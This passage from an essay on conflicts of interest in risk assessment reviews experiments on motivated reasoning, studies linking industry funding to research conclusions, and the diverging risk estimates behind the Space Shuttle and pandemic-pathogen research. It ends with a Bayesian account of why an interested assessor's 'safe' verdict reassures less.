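In the third row, the authors do the second check themselves and are assumed to catch the same proportions as before. Fewer errors remain, but understatements now outnumber overstatements by 25 to 1. In the last row, people who want to stop the projects do the second check instead. They find 90 per cent of the understatements and half of the overstatements, which leaves five errors, evenly split between the two kinds. This is part of the reasoning behind adversarial review, in which one team's job is to find how a project could cause disaster. If the authors had been campaigners who wanted to find danger, their own recheck would have left 25 overstatements and 5 understatements.

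The percentages are made up, and nobody knows the real ones for any group of risk assessors. But experiments can show whether giving honest people an interest changes their answers.

### Predicting a judge's award

In a long series of experiments, pairs of participants read 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. One played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both knew that a real judge had read the same papers, and both had to guess the judge's award. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs in the earlier experiments guessed almost twice as much as defendants on average.

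The participants had the same information and were randomly assigned to a side, so the difference must have come from the role. They also had a reason to guess well, because in the 1997 experiment the researchers gave money or course credit for guesses close to the judge's figure of $30,560.

An earlier version, which Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff published with Colin Camerer in 1995, varied when people learned their role. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the papers, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $18,500 in the first group and $7,000 in the second. Both groups had the same interest in the outcome when they guessed, but only the first had it in mind while reading. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein conclude from this research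 that the bias arises because people evaluate the information selectively.

Kunda reports Philip Tetlock's finding that people who expected to have to justify their judgements made fewer errors, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards made no difference. An outside review announced when a safety report is nearly finished may therefore come too late to change how the report's authors read the evidence, though the reviewers may still find mistakes.

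The effect of learning one's role early may be smaller than the 1995 figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers in a laboratory. As in 1995, pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis assigned most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, because the direction matched and because the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the difference in settlements. That seems generous, since the results give some support to the mechanism but very little to the original effect size.

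The 1997 experiment tested a remedy on 98 MBA students. Half had to write down the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $21,783 without this exercise and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. However, the sample was only 49 pairs, and the exercise included a hint about which way to adjust, since plaintiffs were told that awards are often lower than they expect and defendants that awards are often higher. A hint alone may not be enough, because Babcock and colleagues had found earlier that telling people about the bias had no effect.

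These participants were students, but studies have also found bias in professionals. Stark and Milyavsky, whose own study randomly assigned 468 law students to represent a plaintiff or a defendant, note that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness in practising lawyers. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study that found similar biases in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. However, lawyers and negotiators take a side as part of their job, which risk assessors are not supposed to do.

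### Experts who know who hired them

Forensic psychologists are closer to risk assessors, because a court expects their honest opinion whichever side pays for it. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. The researchers led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. The experts then scored each offender on two standard risk instruments.

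Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. In the largest comparison, the two groups differed by 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average expert on the prosecution side scored the offender higher than about 80 per cent of those on the defence side. The bias was greater on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which required more personal judgement, than on an instrument that mostly counts facts such as past convictions.

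This experiment is probably the most relevant of these to risk assessment. The participants were trained professionals making the kind of judgement they make at work, and they were assigned to sides at random, so we can rule out that prosecutors had picked severe experts. But some experts did not lean towards the side that paid them. The desired answer is also unusually obvious in an adversarial trial, whereas a laboratory that asks its own physicists for a safety report rarely tells them what to conclude, although they can probably guess what it wants.

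In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether people with a conflict of interest knowingly report what their client wants. Participants estimated the value of a company while acting for an interested party, such as its buyer or seller. They gave both a public estimate and a private one, for which they had a clear incentive to be objective. The private estimates were biased in the same direction as the public ones. It seems that participants believed their own biased estimates, in which case asking them to be honest would have changed nothing.

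Rewards for accuracy also failed to remove the bias in the lawsuit and factory experiments, though Hutmacher and colleagues cite several recent studies in which incentives or feedback reduced motivated reasoning somewhat. But people can only be rewarded for an accurate answer if somebody knows what it is. The researchers knew which factory each participant was in, while nobody knows the true chance of a catastrophe.

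### Seeing bias in other people

People often fail to notice their own bias, which makes it hard to correct. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked Stanford students and airport travellers how prone they and others were to various biases. Participants rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their classmates and their fellow travellers. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how this tendency could have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated parts of this work in three preregistered experiments with a total of 969 participants, and again found that people thought themselves less biased than others.

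When Babcock and colleagues told participants in the lawsuit experiments about the self-serving bias, the participants expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune.

Expertise may make motivated reasoning worse. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Taber and Lodge (2000) on gun control and affirmative action, in which politically knowledgeable students were more biased, apparently because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. Later evidence is mixed. Hutmacher and colleagues cite some studies in which people with better scientific reasoning showed less motivated reasoning, and others in which such people used their skill to defend what they already thought.

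An assessor's assurance that her position hasn't influenced her is nearly worthless as evidence, because we would expect to hear it whether or not it was true. Her critics also have trouble seeing their own bias. Someone who has learned to spot motivated reasoning in physicists may just have a new reason to dismiss the ones he already disagreed with.

### When disclosure backfires

The most common response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that readers can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make the advice worse. Their participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance, with help from an adviser who got a closer look. Advisers whose pay depended on the estimator's accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who were paid more if the estimator guessed too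 high suggested about $20 when the estimator didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the estimator did.

Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate, since they had given fair warning. They may also have expected the estimators to discount their advice and raised their figures to compensate. The estimators did discount the advice, but by too little, and they earned less on average than estimators who had not been warned.

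Later experiments are more encouraging about disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more refused it when they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias in settings that reminded advisers of a duty to put their clients first. So disclosure seems to help when people can avoid the conflict or are reminded of a strong professional norm. Avoiding the conflict is hard when the whole field shares it.

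Even so, the coin experiment is a weak argument for secrecy, because it involved strangers and a jar of coins, and the advisers had no reputation to lose. Readers of a safety report need to know who wrote it, but they won't be able to work out from the disclosure how far to adjust the risk estimate.

### From an hour's task to a year's work

Most of these experiments took an hour or two, while a serious safety assessment can take a team many months, which could reduce the bias. The team has time to recheck its work, its members may be keen to find each other's mistakes, and a major error would damage their professional reputations. Kunda reviews good evidence that people reason more carefully when an error would have bad consequences or when they must defend their conclusions, but she adds that the extra care doesn't help if they don't know a better method.

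Bias could also be greater in a real assessment than in a short experiment. A participant who plays a plaintiff for forty minutes has very little invested in the role. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning is strongest when a conclusion matters to someone's identity, and a scientist who has spent twenty years on a project has much of their identity tied to it. Longer work also involves more decisions that could be slightly biased, and these biases will add up if they all favour the same conclusion. If everyone on the team wants the same answer, colleagues who recheck the work will tend to miss the same errors.

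The laboratory evidence supports the modest claim that an interest can change what honest people conclude, often in a predictable direction, even when they have a reason to be accurate. The experiments don't measure how large the effect would be in a year-long study by specialists, so it would be a mistake to use the 0.85 from the forensic study to adjust an estimate of the risk from a collider. A direct test would have to give a large stake in a project to some scientists in a group, chosen at random, and then have the whole group assess its dangers for a year. This would be expensive and very hard to arrange.

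### Choosing the assessor

A sponsor can get a biased result without changing anyone's mind, by choosing assessors who already hold the view it wants. Suppose 100 competent assessors study a new technology honestly, and 20 conclude that the danger is negligible, 60 that it deserves some concern and 20 that it is serious. A company that has read their earlier papers hires five from the first group. All five write honest, reassuring reports and would have written the same reports unpaid, so an investigation of their integrity would find no fault. A campaign group could get five honest warnings in the same way by hiring from the last group.

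*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that industry funding can bias an entire scientific community even if no individual is corrupt. In the paper's model, researchers use different methods, some of which happen to favour a company's product. The company funds the researchers who already use those methods. With more money they publish more, and because universities reward productive scientists, their methods spread. The paper's historical example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Researchers who measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular got good results, and industry supported them. A large trial in the late 1980s counted deaths instead, and found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

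Scholars disagree about how often industry money has such effects. *Public research and private knowledge* (Leefmann, Böttcher and colleagues, 2023) introduces a later review by Holman, who found that researchers in science policy mostly regard ties between industry and universities as beneficial, while philosophers of science mostly regard them as corrosive. In the same collection, Vlasta Sikimić warns that public funding can threaten the integrity of research too.

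People can select themselves into research on catastrophic risks, or into building the technologies in question, without a sponsor choosing them. A young physicist who thought that colliders might destroy the Earth would be unlikely to make a career of building them, and someone who thought advanced AI posed no danger would be unlikely to spend her life studying how to prevent it. Each field therefore consists largely of people who found its assumptions believable before they joined. Their agreement may look like independent confirmation, but some of it only reflects who chose to enter the field.

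Selection and the distortion of an individual's judgement have different remedies. Listing the weaknesses in one's own case might reduce distortion, but it would do little about selection, since the five assessors whom the company hired have no distortion to remove. Choosing assessors without regard to their known views, or from both ends of the range of opinion, would help with selection. If a sponsor has picked authors for their opinions, we learn hardly more from ten reassuring reports than from one.

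## Whether interested assessors reach different conclusions

If a stake biases people's judgement, or if sponsors hire assessors who already agree with them, then people with and without a stake should give different answers to the same question. Researchers have looked for this difference mainly in medicine, tobacco and agriculture. They sort published studies by who paid for them or who employed their authors, and count how often each group reached the conclusion a company would want. Nobody has a comparable collection of studies on catastrophic risks, but in a few high-hazard cases people in different positions have made numerical estimates of the same danger.

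### Reviews of passive smoking

In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Review articles sum up existing research, so in principle their authors could all draw on the same evidence. Two assessors graded the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero counted a review as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew an author had taken the industry's money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

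*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (British Medical Journal, 1998) reports that 39 of 106 reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Of the 31 reviews linked to the tobacco industry, 29 reached that conclusion (94 per cent), compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent).

The same news item misreads an odds ratio when it claims that an affiliated review was "88 times more likely" to find no harm. Of the affiliated reviews, 29 of 31 (94 per cent) found no harm, compared with 10 of the 75 others (13 per cent), so affiliated reviews were about seven times as likely to do so, which is still a large difference. The odds were 29 to 2 among affiliated reviews and 10 to 65 among the rest, a ratio of about 94. Adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status lowered that ratio to 88.4. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16.4 to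 476.5, largely because only two affiliated reviews went against the industry.

After Barnes and Bero made these adjustments, affiliation was the only factor that predicted a finding of no harm. A reader who graded the reviews on quality would have learned little about which conclusion each one reached.

The tobacco case is extreme, though, because the companies were running a campaign. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* draws on internal documents that lawsuits forced the companies to release. Lawyers and executives chose which projects to fund, and the notes of a 1988 industry meeting in London record a proposal for teams of scientists in key countries to "keep the controversy alive". The 94 per cent figure therefore shows what an industry can get by choosing its reviewers, and is a poor guide to how far a conflict of interest would shift an honest assessor's judgement.

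### Company money in clinical trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials covered by those papers at more than 8,000.

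Sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product 1.27 times as often as other studies, with a confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50% of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies' overall conclusions were favourable 1.34 times as often. Risk assessors are asked about harms, but only four papers compared findings about them. Their pooled ratio was 1.37, with an interval of 0.64 to 2.93, so they don't show whether sponsorship affects reported harms.

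The reviewers also checked for flaws in method known to produce misleading results, such as poor assignment of patients to treatments. Sponsored studies did no worse than others on most of these and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concludes that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

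Not every field shows the pattern. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical research, lists 11 earlier studies, five of which found an association with sponsorship and six of which didn't. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of infant formula additives and found no significant link between funding and conclusions.

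A non-significant result may mean only that a study was too small, and this one probably was. In the formula trials, 32 of 40 industry-funded studies (80 per cent) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of 11 with other declared funding (64 per cent). The ratio, 1.26, is almost the same as Cochrane's, but 11 trials are far too few to distinguish it from chance.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports more recent figures for 409 trials with some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials that industry funded entirely and 80 per cent of those it funded in part. The gap was similar between trials with an industry author (91 per cent) and those without one (79 per cent). Trials with disappointing results are probably cited less, so these percentages are likely to be higher than in trials generally.

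### Genetically modified crops

Research on genetically modified crops comes closer to risk assessment, because much of it is about whether a new technology is safe. It also lets us examine an author's salary and a study's funding separately as possible sources of bias.

Diels, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, examined 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of genetically modified foods. All 41 articles with an author employed in the industry reached conclusions favourable to the industry. Of the 53 articles without such an author, 39 were favourable, 12 were unfavourable and two were neutral. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

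The study found no effect of funding. Five of the six articles with a funding conflict were favourable (83 per cent), as were 29 of the 37 without one (78 per cent). But six articles are too few to show much, and 49 of the 94 did not declare their funding. Only seven of the 41 with an industry author declared theirs, so the funding test left out most of the research in which companies were involved. These results therefore don't show that employment affects conclusions but funding does not.

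Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016) used a much larger sample in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*. They reviewed research on crops that make a bacterial toxin that kills insects, and could establish whether a conflict existed for 579 articles. They counted an article as having a conflict if an author worked for a company or a company funded the work, so we can't tell from their result which of the two mattered. They classified each article's conclusion without looking at who had written or paid for it.

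Articles with a conflict of interest were favourable 49 per cent more often, partly because of their subject. Some articles were about how well the crops controlled pests, and others were about how long the protection would last before the insects became resistant. Research on resistance produces more unfavourable results, and authors with a conflict studied it less often.

| Subject of the article | Favourable, with a conflict | Favourable, without a conflict |
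|---|---|---|
| How well the crop controls pests | 81 of 117 (69%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| How long the protection lasts | 42 of 112 (38%) | 69 of 245 (28%) |
| Both | 123 of 229 (54%) | 126 of 350 (36%) |

The overall gap is 18 percentage points. Guillemaud and colleagues attribute about 7 points to the choice of subject and about 12 to differences within each subject (the two overlap slightly). The 7 points could arise even if no article contained a biased sentence. In a catastrophic-risk assessment, the equivalent would be a team that analyses only the dangers it can rule out.

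### Do sponsors simply back winners?

Suppose that half of all new drugs work. A public agency tests 100 of them without knowing which work, and 50 trials have favourable results. A company first tests its drugs privately and pays for full trials of only the promising ones, 64% of which work. Even if every trial is honest, the company's trials will be favourable 1.28 times as often as the agency's, which is about the ratio Cochrane found.

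Sponsored studies may reach more favourable conclusions because sponsors back better products, not because the studies are biased. This is the main rival explanation for the whole literature, and comparing published studies can't easily rule it out. Diels and colleagues mention it but had no data to test it. Cochrane found that sponsored trials were as well run as others, but we would expect that whether the sponsors had backed good drugs or had biased the trials in ways the checks miss. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival and otherwise run the trial well.

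Another Cochrane result counts against the innocent explanation. Conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83. Choosing a good drug would explain good results, but not conclusions that fail to match them. However, this finding is based on only six papers.

In the crop study, Guillemaud and colleagues also identified the most prolific author on each paper and adjusted for that person's general tendency to report favourable results. For a given author and subject, a favourable conclusion was still more likely when there was a conflict of interest, by 26 per cent for pest control and 50 per cent for durability. Optimistic scientists attracting company money therefore can't explain the whole difference. But the companies might have supported research on their better crops, or the methods might have differed, with more work in laboratories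 and less in fields.

An association between conflicts and favourable results might even arise after the research is over, because the results affect whose names appear on the paper. A company might ask to have its name left off a study that turned out badly, and an academic with favourable results might be readier to invite a company scientist to be a co-author.

The passive-smoking reviews all assessed the same hazard, so their differences can't be explained by sponsors choosing to fund products that were likely to do well. But the reviewers with industry ties may have already held different views. Only random assignment addresses this problem, as in the experiment where forensic psychologists scored offenders differently depending on which side they believed had hired them. The field studies show less clearly that an interest caused the difference, but they do show that differences like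 those found in experiments also occur in published science.

A laboratory might also propose only experiments that it has good reason to think are safe. Most of its reassuring reports would then be correct, and a high rate of reassurance would be weak evidence of bias.

### Which group is right?

A difference between two groups' conclusions doesn't show which group, if either, is right. In the crop studies, 54 per cent of articles with a conflict of interest were favourable, compared with 36 per cent of the others. Perhaps authors with a conflict judged the crops too favourably, but the others may have judged them too harshly, or both may have been wrong in the same direction.

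Independent scientists have incentives too. Guillemaud and colleagues found that articles on durability, where unfavourable results were more common, attracted 23 to 51 per cent more citations than articles on pest control. Academics who want to be cited therefore have a reason to look for resistant insects. The researchers also wanted to test whether financial ties to opponents of these crops made unfavourable results more likely, but they found no such ties.

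*Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* looked for conflicts of interest in 35 studies that people cite as evidence that genetically modified food is harmful. All 35 declared no competing interests, but three came from a group supported by a committee whose funder had backed campaigns against the technology. The article reports that 40 per cent of the 35 were free of conflicts, compared with 58 per cent of studies supporting the food's safety.

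That comparison is misleading, because 17 of the 35 gave no funding information. Only four, or 11 per cent, had an identifiable conflict. The 58 per cent comes from a 2015 survey by Sanchez, which found identifiable conflicts in about 26 per cent of its articles, a higher rate than among the critics. Guillemaud and colleagues also point out that Sanchez worked for an organisation funded by companies that develop these crops.

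The people who study the funding effect have positions of their own. Lisa Bero co-wrote the passive-smoking study, the Cochrane review and, with Grundy, the paper that defends a strict focus on money. She discloses that her work on tobacco received grants from the American Cancer Society. She accepts that public health groups, like companies, can be expected to present risks in a way that suits their policies. The assessors in the passive-smoking study didn't know who had written each review, which was a sensible protection against her own expectations, and others can repeat the count.

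Research on the health effects of smoke settled the argument about passive smoking. Bero describes a large European study, published in 1998, which found that lung cancer risk was 16 per cent higher in non-smokers married to smokers and 17 per cent higher in those exposed at work. Reviews by American and Californian agencies also found that the smoke caused disease. We can say from this research that the affiliated reviewers were wrong, but we couldn't have known it from their affiliation alone.

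### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which insiders gave very different estimates of the chance of a disaster and events later showed who was closer. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven shortly after launch in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

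The figures had different starting points. Feynman describes a safety officer who found 121 failures in the records of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early mistakes, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket and that special care might get the risk slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and argued that the chance of success on a crewed vehicle had to be close to 1.

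NASA's managers seem to have confused how safe the shuttle needed to be with how safe it was. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), an essay on how people discuss extreme risks, describes 1 in 100,000 as the risk the managers said they aimed for, which would fit this explanation. Having a target is fine, but this one wasn't based on evidence about rockets.

The programme had lost two shuttles in 135 flights when it ended in 2011, a rate of about 1.5 per cent. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right for every flight, and about 39 per cent if the engineers' figure had been. Because two losses is a small number, the record is compatible with an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 20. The engineers' estimate falls within that range, while the managers' estimate is nearly 200 times smaller than its lower end.

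The shuttle's risk also changed over time, which the average doesn't show. NASA's retrospective study, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what engineers had learned over 30 years to recalculate the risk at different stages of the programme. It concluded that the shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight in 1981, according to a news report reproduced by collectSPACE. Even 1 in 100 may therefore have been too optimistic for the early flights. Luck also affected the loss rate. Big Think describes a mission, STS-27, that survived serious damage to its heat shield. A third loss would have raised the rate to 2.2 per cent.

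John Shannon, who managed the programme at the end, said there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. Nobody could have known the exact figure, but the safety officer's count of earlier rockets was available and would have ruled out 1 in 100,000 as a serious estimate.

It's harder to say how much of the gap came from the managers' interests. Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or may have believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. The engineers' jobs depended on the shuttle too, so a stake in the programme can't fully explain the gap. The engineers also knew the hardware better. They gave Feynman their estimates after the accident, which may have made them more pessimistic, although the managers had seen the same accident.

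The night before the launch provides better evidence of pressure. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals that failed, warned that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. Price, who interviewed two of the engineers, recounts that Thiokol's managers at first agreed and formally recommended a delay. Officials at NASA, Thiokol's customer, objected angrily. The managers then put on their "management hats" and approved the launch, though the temperature forecast and the test data hadn't changed in those few hours.

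The history of NASA's moon programme suggests that assessors should not always prefer the more pessimistic estimate. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the agency's long resistance to calculating probabilities of failure. In the 1960s a contractor had estimated the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home at less than 5 per cent, and NASA's head feared that publishing such numbers would do irreparable harm. Six of the seven attempted landings then succeeded. NASA therefore had some reason to distrust such calculations, although it was also convenient to stop making them.

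### Accidents with pandemic pathogens

Assessors disagree far more widely about research on viruses that might cause a pandemic, and no outcome has settled the disagreement. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk by multiplying two probabilities. The first was the chance of an accidental infection, about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year, based on American records of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of high-containment work. The second was the chance that one infected worker would start a global spread, which was 5 to 60 per cent in models of outbreaks. The result is a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does the work. They put the expected deaths at between 2,000 and 1.4 million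 per laboratory-year.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam whose experiments were at the centre of the dispute, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He argued that the general record didn't apply to his laboratory, which had stronger containment, vaccinated its staff and had plans to treat and isolate anyone exposed. After lowering the risk for each of these precautions, he concluded that an accidental infection there should spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

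The lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby amounts to one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Their highest estimate of the chance of spread is only 12 times their lowest. Nearly all the disagreement is about how much one laboratory's safeguards reduce the risk.

Fouchier was right that averages can mislead. A well-run laboratory should do better than the general record, and the infections in that record mostly involved other organisms. Lipsitch and Inglesby also had to assume that a laboratory strain would spread well between people, which nobody had shown. But multiplying many small probabilities works only if the safeguards fail independently, and a tired or careless worker might defeat several on the same day. If that happened even once in a million years, it would be 33,000 times more frequent than Fouchier's estimate.

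Both sides had a stake in the outcome. A moratorium would have stopped Fouchier's experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly called for one, and Lipsitch had helped found a group that campaigned to restrict the work, so a low estimate would have embarrassed them. Each estimate supported its authors' known position, but this doesn't make the two equally credible. The higher one starts from accidents that took place, and its conclusion would hold even with a fairly large error in either of its two numbers, while the lower one is right only if every safeguard works almost perfectly.

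The US National Institutes of Health, which funded research of this kind, commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study its risks and benefits. Gryphon had no experiments of its own to protect, though its client had an interest in the field. In its 2016 report, Gryphon concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict reliably how often accidents would cause infections. It didn't choose between the two figures, and mostly compared the risk of altered viruses with that of existing ones. That was probably the right answer, but it left governments without an estimate of the absolute risk.

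Estimates of the risk can't be checked against experience any time soon, because ruling out even the highest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby would take about 3,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, and ruling out the lowest would take about 30,000.

### Events that have never happened

The funding studies measure how often authors reach a conclusion favorable to the funder, not how far they understate a probability. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 therefore can't be used to adjust a laboratory's risk estimate. The shuttle and pathogen cases do compare probabilities, but people remember them because the gaps were so large. Nobody has compared the estimates of interested and disinterested assessors across a representative sample of hazards. The two groups may have agreed in many cases that no one thought worth writing about.

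There are reasons to expect more bias in assessments of unprecedented disasters than in clinical trials. A trial has a control group and usually a plan written in advance, so it leaves less to the assessor's discretion. Past events also make it easier to check an estimate. The space shuttle's managers underestimated the risk of losing a shuttle by a factor of hundreds or more, even though thousands of rockets had already flown. Without those flights, it would have been much harder to show that their estimate was unreasonable.

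On the other hand, some of the worst examples may not apply to assessments of new technologies. Tobacco companies were defending a product they already sold, through a campaign run partly by lawyers, whereas a physicist writes a safety report for colleagues who will read it closely.

These comparisons are also difficult when a whole field has a stake, because they all need a group without the interest. Researchers could compare company scientists with university scientists because both were competent to study the crops, and the shuttle's engineers could contradict its managers. Without a disinterested group, the estimates might agree closely and still be biased, and a comparison would not detect the bias.

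## Why doubt can be reasonable before any error is found

When nearly everyone competent to judge a project wants it to go ahead, readers may have no disinterested group to compare the assessors with. Perhaps nobody has found a mistake in the safety report either. Readers can still have a good reason to be less reassured by it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most readers can't check the reasoning in a safety report, so they rely on the assessor's word.
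2. The weight of her word depends on how likely she would have been to say "safe" if the project had been dangerous.
3. A conflict of interest in favour of the project raises that likelihood.
4. So her "safe" should reassure readers less than the same verdict from an equally competent assessor with no stake, whether or not her report contains an error.

The third premise needs evidence about how people behave. The experiment with forensic psychologists supports it well, and the differences between company-funded and independent research support it less well. Both are evidence of general tendencies, so a particular assessor may be an exception.

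### How much a "safe" is worth

Suppose readers know, before any assessment, that 1 per cent of projects of a certain kind are dangerous. Out of 10,000 projects, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. An assessor who calls 99 per cent of the safe projects "safe" passes 9,801 of them and raises false alarms about the other 99. The value of her "safe" verdict depends on how many of the 100 dangerous projects she also passes.

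| How often she calls a dangerous project "safe" | Dangerous projects passed | Safe projects passed | Chance that a project she passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10 | 9,801 | about 0.1% |
| 50% of the time | 50 | 9,801 | about 0.5% |
| Always | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

If readers start by assuming a 1 per cent risk, a verdict of "safe" from an assessor who misses a tenth of dangers lowers their estimate to about 0.1 per cent. If the assessor misses half of them, the estimate falls only to about 0.5 per cent, and if the assessor calls everything safe, it stays at 1 per cent. Johnson (2017) reports, in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, that a theorist at CERN, the European physics laboratory, described its safety reviews as a "foregone conclusion". A verdict that was a foregone conclusion would also leave the estimate at 1 per cent, unless earlier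 evidence had already settled the matter.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same figures. Readers divide the chance of a "safe" verdict on a safe project by the chance of the same verdict on a dangerous one. The higher this ratio, the more the verdict should reassure them. The ratio is about 10 in the first row, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

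All three assessors might study the same safe project and write identical reports without error. Readers should still respond to the reports differently, because the assessors would have behaved differently from one another if the project had been dangerous.

Readers seldom know which kind of assessor they have. If they think she is equally likely to miss 10 per cent or 50 per cent of dangers, they should expect her to miss 30 of the 100 dangerous projects, which leaves a risk of about 0.3 per cent. So they can trust her assessment less without believing that she is biased, as long as they think she is more likely to be biased than someone with nothing to gain.

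None of the risks in the table is higher than 1 per cent. Doubt about the assessor makes the report less reassuring, but it doesn't by itself give readers reason to think the project is more dangerous than they thought before reading the report. For a verdict of "safe" to raise the risk above 1 per cent, the assessor would have to be more likely to give it to a dangerous project than to a safe one. That could happen if a company commissioned safety reports only on the projects that worried its engineers, but then the evidence of danger would be the company's decision to commission a report.

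Losing the reassurance can still matter a great deal. With 8 billion lives at stake, a 0.1 per cent risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths and a 1 per cent risk to 80 million.

The 1 per cent starting figure is the least certain part of the example. Nobody has a record of 10,000 comparable projects, so a real reader has to guess it. A reader who starts at one in a trillion has little to worry about even if she ignores the report, but one who starts at one in ten badly needs an assessor she can trust. Two readers can therefore agree about how far to discount a report and still disagree about whether the project should go ahead.

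### Doubt without evidence of danger

In *Experts*, a paper on how lay people can judge between specialists, Goldman (2001) imagines that you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You have reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The blindfold removes your reason for thinking that the last car was a red Ford, as he said, but gives you no reason to think that it was some other car.

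Philosophers call this an undercutting doubt, which is a reason to trust a piece of evidence less that is not itself evidence for the opposite conclusion. If a second bystander with a clear view of the road had said that the car was blue, that would have been evidence against the first man's claim. The blindfold only means that what he says doesn't depend on the car's color. A conflict of interest is much milder than a blindfold, because an interested assessor does look at the project and her verdict still depends on the facts, though less reliably.

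Another example is a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then learns that the oxygen in her cabin has been low for some time, and that people short of oxygen make mistakes in arithmetic while feeling clear-headed. She goes through the sum again and it still looks right. It may well be right, but she would be foolish to stake her life on it, and her second check is worth little because she did it in the same condition as the first. Philosophers call this kind of information higher-order evidence because it concerns the quality of her reasoning and has no direct bearing on the fuel.

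A shortage of oxygen impairs nearly everyone, whereas some of the forensic experts showed no bias towards the side that had hired them. A known conflict of interest should therefore lower our confidence less than a known shortage of oxygen would. But like the pilot, the assessor can't feel whether something is wrong with her judgment, so she can't remove the doubt by examining her conscience.

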